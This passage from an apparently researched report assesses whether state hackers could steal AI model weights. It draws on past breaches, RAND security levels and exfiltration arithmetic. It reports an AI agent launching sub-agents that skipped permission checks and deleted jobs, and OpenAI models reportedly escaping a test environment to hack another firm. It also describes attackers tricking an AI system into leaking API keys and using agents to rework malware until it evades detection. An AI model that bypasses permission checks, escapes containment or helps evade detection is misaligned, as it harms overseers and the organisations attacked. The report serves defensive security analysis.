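or about 0.24%. It is more than 99.7% likely that at least one theft happened without an insider. It is also about 83% likely that at least one of the five did involve an insider, but that doesn't matter if the only question is whether remote theft can happen.

The real cases are probably not independent. Google links the group that stole Microsoft's signing key to both Aurora and the RSA theft, so if that group often recruits insiders, it may have had help in all three. Several cases also had the same investigators. Mandiant worked on the intrusions at Google, F5 and Safe{Wallet}, among others, and if its methods tend to miss insiders, it could have missed one each time.

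A link like this can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 20% chance that state hackers routinely have inside help, in which case each of the five thefts has a 90% chance of a hidden insider. Otherwise such help is rare, and each has a 15% chance. Each theft still has a 30% chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But the chance that all five had an insider is now

0.2 × 0.9⁵ + 0.8 × 0.15⁵ ≈ 0.118,

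or nearly 12%, almost 50 times as high as before.

The argument doesn't require the cases to be independent, because the chance that every theft had an insider can't be higher than the chance that the best-documented one did. If investigators have traced one intruder's route so well that the chance of an insider is only 3%, the chance that all five thefts had one is at most 3%. One well-documented case like Safe{Wallet} is therefore stronger evidence than several like SolarWinds.

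These cases don't give a success rate for remote theft, because we don't know how many attempts hackers made. Five known successes would mean a 50% success rate if hackers had tried ten times, but 0.5% if they had tried a thousand. Companies rarely announce failed attacks and may not notice them. Some successful thefts also go unnoticed, which would make the true rate higher than the known cases suggest.

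The cases also can't show whether states prefer hacking to recruiting insiders, since this report includes only cases where hackers broke in. Even a complete list of public thefts could mislead. If states had stolen 100 crown jewels by hacking and 100 through insiders, but only 20 of the hacks and 5 of the insider thefts became public, hacking would look four times as common as insider theft when the two were equally common.

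The public record could also be biased the other way, toward insider cases. Prosecutors can arrest an insider who lives in the United States and present the evidence in court, as they did with Ding, but they could not easily arrest the five Chinese officers indicted in 2014. A company may prefer to dismiss a dishonest employee quietly, but it may be just as reluctant to admit that it was hacked.

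## What the cases imply for AI model weights

The case for thinking that state hackers could steal AI model weights is partly an argument by analogy. It has three premises:

1. State hackers have remotely stolen crown-jewel assets from technology firms.
2. AI developers are similar firms with similar defenses.
3. Model weights are about as easy to steal as the assets those firms lost.

The first premise is well supported, but many of the victims had weaknesses that a careful AI developer would avoid. Hackers stole Google's source code before the company required hardware login keys or rebuilt its internal network. At Safe{Wallet} and 3CX, one employee's access was enough to reach a crown jewel. Microsoft's signing key is the best example of a large modern firm losing something it tried hard to isolate, but nobody knows how the hackers got it. The other two premises depend on evidence about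 AI developers themselves.

### RAND's levels of attackers and security

The usual scale for judging whether an AI developer could protect its weights from theft by a state comes from a 2024 RAND study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts. RAND sorts hacking operations into five levels by resources and skill, and defines a matching security level for each.

| Security level | What a company at this level can probably stop |
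|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 of them a year |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level keeps the protections of the levels below it and adds more. At level three, for example, few people can use the weights, and they do so through software that makes copying difficult. Level four adds isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave it.

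The levels describe operations rather than the governments that run them. A state that guesses the password to an old test account is running a low-budget operation, and a level-three company should be able to stop it. Level three would therefore probably have prevented some of the state intrusions in these cases, including the one into Microsoft's executive email. It would be much less reliable against hackers willing to spend a year inside a supplier, as the SolarWinds hackers did.

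RAND also scored the likelihood that a single operation at each level would succeed with each of its 38 attack methods. It assumed the victim was an average technology company with level-one security, so the scores probably overstate the danger to a better-defended AI developer.

RAND cites Google and Microsoft, among others, as evidence that companies can invest heavily in security and still suffer severe breaches. The Google example is Operation Aurora, and the Microsoft example is a 2022 theft of source code by Lapsus$, a criminal group. If criminals could take Microsoft's code, a state presumably could too, but neither example involves model weights.

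### How well AI developers are defended

According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had rated it and OpenAI at or just below level three without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, but Anthropic agrees that it could not reliably stop a capable state. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic says its protections are not meant to stop state hackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic also says that no leading AI developer currently meets the standard of stopping such hackers.

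Even so, the defenses Anthropic describes are stronger than those of most victims in these cases. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed ten protections for its weights. Four of them address weaknesses that hackers exploited elsewhere:

- **Employees' devices run only approved software.** The Safe{Wallet} developer ran a fake investment program.
- **Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.** The LastPass hackers used an engineer's home computer.
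- **A second employee must approve access to the weights.** At LastPass, any one of four engineers could decrypt the backups alone.
- **Sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials.** Hackers used stolen tokens from their own computers against both Safe{Wallet} and Microsoft.

The second premise is therefore too simple. A method that worked against LastPass in 2022 would probably fail against Anthropic if these protections work as described, but the public can't check whether they do. The security blog reports that the August document withholds caveats about six of the ten protections and doesn't identify which six.

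The August document also describes a monitoring failure. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. It thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Many of the hacked companies had the same difficulty working out what intruders had done.

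*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers are trying to improve their security by recruiting from American intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA in OpenAI's case. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and should be required to.

### How weights differ from keys, code and bulk files

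The third premise treats very different assets as if they were equally easy to steal.

| | Signing key | Source code | Bulk files and email | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A page or two of text | Up to hundreds of gigabytes | Gigabytes to terabytes | Often terabytes |
| Copies | Ideally very few | Many, including on engineers' computers | Many | Several, for research and for customers |
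| People who need direct access | Almost none | Often thousands | Most employees, for some files | Few, if staff work through restricted software |
| Must stay online | Yes, to sign tokens | Yes, for engineers | Usually | Yes, to answer customers |
| Can the owner cancel a stolen copy? | Yes, by replacing the key | No | No | No |

The size of model weights is an AI developer's biggest defensive advantage. But APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one victim, so large thefts are possible if nobody limits or notices the outbound traffic.

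To illustrate how much a limit helps, suppose that a model's weights take up two terabytes and that hackers could compress them to half a terabyte by rounding the numbers. The rounding would lower the model's quality somewhat.

| Rate at which data leaves | Full copy | Compressed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 21 gigabytes a day, the average in APT1's largest theft | 95 days | 24 days |
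| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 1.4 years |

At APT1's rate, stealing even the full copy would take less than 122 days, the median time that espionage intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected. A transfer limit of one gigabyte a day would make the theft impractical for most intruders.

A developer can't block all outgoing data, because it has to send answers to customers. If its service sends 400 gigabytes of answers a day, hackers who could hide stolen data in an extra 5% of traffic would get 20 gigabytes a day, and a full copy of the weights would take them 100 days. The developer would do better to strictly limit the data leaving the machines that hold the weights and let only finished answers through. It would also have to apply the limit everywhere it keeps a copy of the weights.

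Model weights are hard to protect because there are copies in several places. RAND lists five settings in which a developer may need to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation at another organization. In February 2026 Anthropic offered its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. In its August document, Anthropic warned that new computing capacity is spread across providers whose security varies. Hackers need only one copy, so they can target the least protected, as the LastPass thieves did when they took backups of the vaults.

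Weights are harder to isolate than a signing key, which can stay inside a hardware security module. A large model has to run on many powerful processors, which need the weights in their memory. RAND recommends confidential computing, the memory encryption that Microsoft now uses on its signing machines, but only when it is available.

On the other hand, far fewer people need direct access to weights than to source code, which thousands of people could open at Google and Microsoft. Researchers can use a model through software that returns its answers without letting them copy the weights. Hackers who took over a typical researcher's laptop might therefore get plenty of code but be unable to download the weights.

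These cases are similar enough to weight theft to show that remote theft of weights is a realistic danger, particularly since Anthropic says it can't rule it out. They aren't enough to estimate how likely it is. They also suggest that some assets are easier to steal than others, so hackers who can steal source code may find a protected two-terabyte file of weights much harder to take.

### Why algorithmic insights are easier to steal

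A state might not need the weights if it could learn how to train a similar model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examines the theft of algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build.

Such insights can save a great deal of computing power. According to the study, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Over a year, that is a gain of

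2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

or nearly threefold. Over two years it is eightfold. If that rate still held, a state two years behind could in principle train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power after stealing everything the leader had learned. It would still need the chips, the data and people able to apply the techniques.

Insights sit in people's heads, but also in code, documents and messages, the kind of material that intruders in these cases repeatedly took. They copied code at Google and Microsoft, read engineers' notes at F5 and searched Cloudflare's internal wiki. The cases are therefore a much closer analogy for stealing insights than for stealing weights. One useful technique might fit in a short document, so limiting outgoing data would do almost nothing to protect it.

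The same study weakens the idea that hacking would be a state's natural choice. The experts it consulted rated human intelligence and other methods besides hacking as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels. These methods include recruiting an employee and learning from one who carelessly says too much at a conference. A state can therefore get an insight without a willing insider or a computer intrusion.

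Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up information so that fewer people know a whole technique. This becomes burdensome at the higher levels, where a developer might have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations. Protecting weights requires fewer restrictions on ordinary work because the weights can stay on guarded servers. But a thief who gets the weights may also be able to work out some of the techniques behind them.

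### Known intrusions at AI developers and their suppliers

As of early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading AI model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. RAND cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral, but does not describe either leak as a state theft.

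The known intrusions at AI firms reached assets other than model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of developers' internal models, describes how a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about the company's technology. Nobody has publicly attributed that breach to a state. It illustrates how a hacker can gain insights from staff discussions even if the weights stay safe.

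In April 2026 outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the company had released only to selected organizations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. They had access for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

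The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access. The case is also weak evidence about remote state hackers, since the contractors already had access to a supplier's system and acted knowingly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more determined attempt by a Russian-speaking criminal. The hacker tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, then used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but the hacker tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed. This is encouraging, but a criminal's failure is weak evidence that a state would fail.

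A supply-chain attack linked to North Korea also affected the AI industry in 2026, though no public evidence suggests that the hackers reached any developer's weights.

Skilled intrusions can come from AI models as well as from people and states. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Investigators who treat skill as a sign of state involvement could now be badly wrong.

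The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is only modestly reassuring, because a state could use stolen weights in private, just as it could study stolen source code.

States may also have had less reason to steal weights because companies could copy some of a model's abilities by querying it in bulk. American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this. The models they queried included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic expects weight theft to become more tempting as developers make such copying harder.

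### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI has begun to reduce the labor an intrusion requires. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state group that had used Claude to run much of a spying campaign against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. By September 2026 the company was finding criminals and lone activists using similar methods.

It also found them in the work of a Russian spying operation that it said was consistent with Midnight Blizzard, the group that had read Microsoft executives' email. The hackers had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware. If a product did, the agents rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. Humans stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions.

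Security companies could once slow hackers down by publishing a way to detect their malware, which forced its makers to start again. Anthropic says that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because capable attackers can now replace their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. It sensibly adds "at least in theory", since malware that avoids known detections can still behave suspiciously once it runs.

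AI also makes it easier to look for zero-days. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents examined the software of network appliances around the clock. One of the group's workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those were real, but the group did have working exploits for several kinds of appliance. Making such flaws easier to find would especially help spies like the BRICKSTORM hackers, who hid on these devices.

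Low costs matter most when hackers can afford many attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

for 10 attempts, and about 87% for 100. Real attempts against one company are not independent. They may all fail against the same barrier, and each failure can alert the defenders. Attempts against a developer's many suppliers are closer to independent, which makes the suppliers a weak point.

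The cost of an attack may matter less for the weights themselves. A state that considered them a top priority could already afford a large team, so saving on salaries would not change its decision. Cheaper attacks would make a bigger difference to poorer states and criminal groups that could not try before. Fortune (2026) reported in April that attackers without much technical skill could already run automated attacks on thousands of systems at once.

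In one criminal intrusion that Anthropic studied, the hackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that reviews its alerts the next morning would be too late to protect a signing key, but a strict limit on outgoing data would have kept the hackers from copying out a two-terabyte model by then.

Defenders can use AI too. Before releasing its strongest models more widely, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to them so they can find and fix flaws in important software. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that experts think established security measures can largely control the risks from AI. That is plausible for many of the attacks in these cases. For example, an AI agent with a stolen password can't log in to a system that also requires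 a hardware key unless it finds a way around that requirement.

Anthropic's evidence is incomplete because the company can study only hackers who use its models. Of the misuse it reported, only one case, which involved distillation, used its most powerful models. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring and use it to break into another company.
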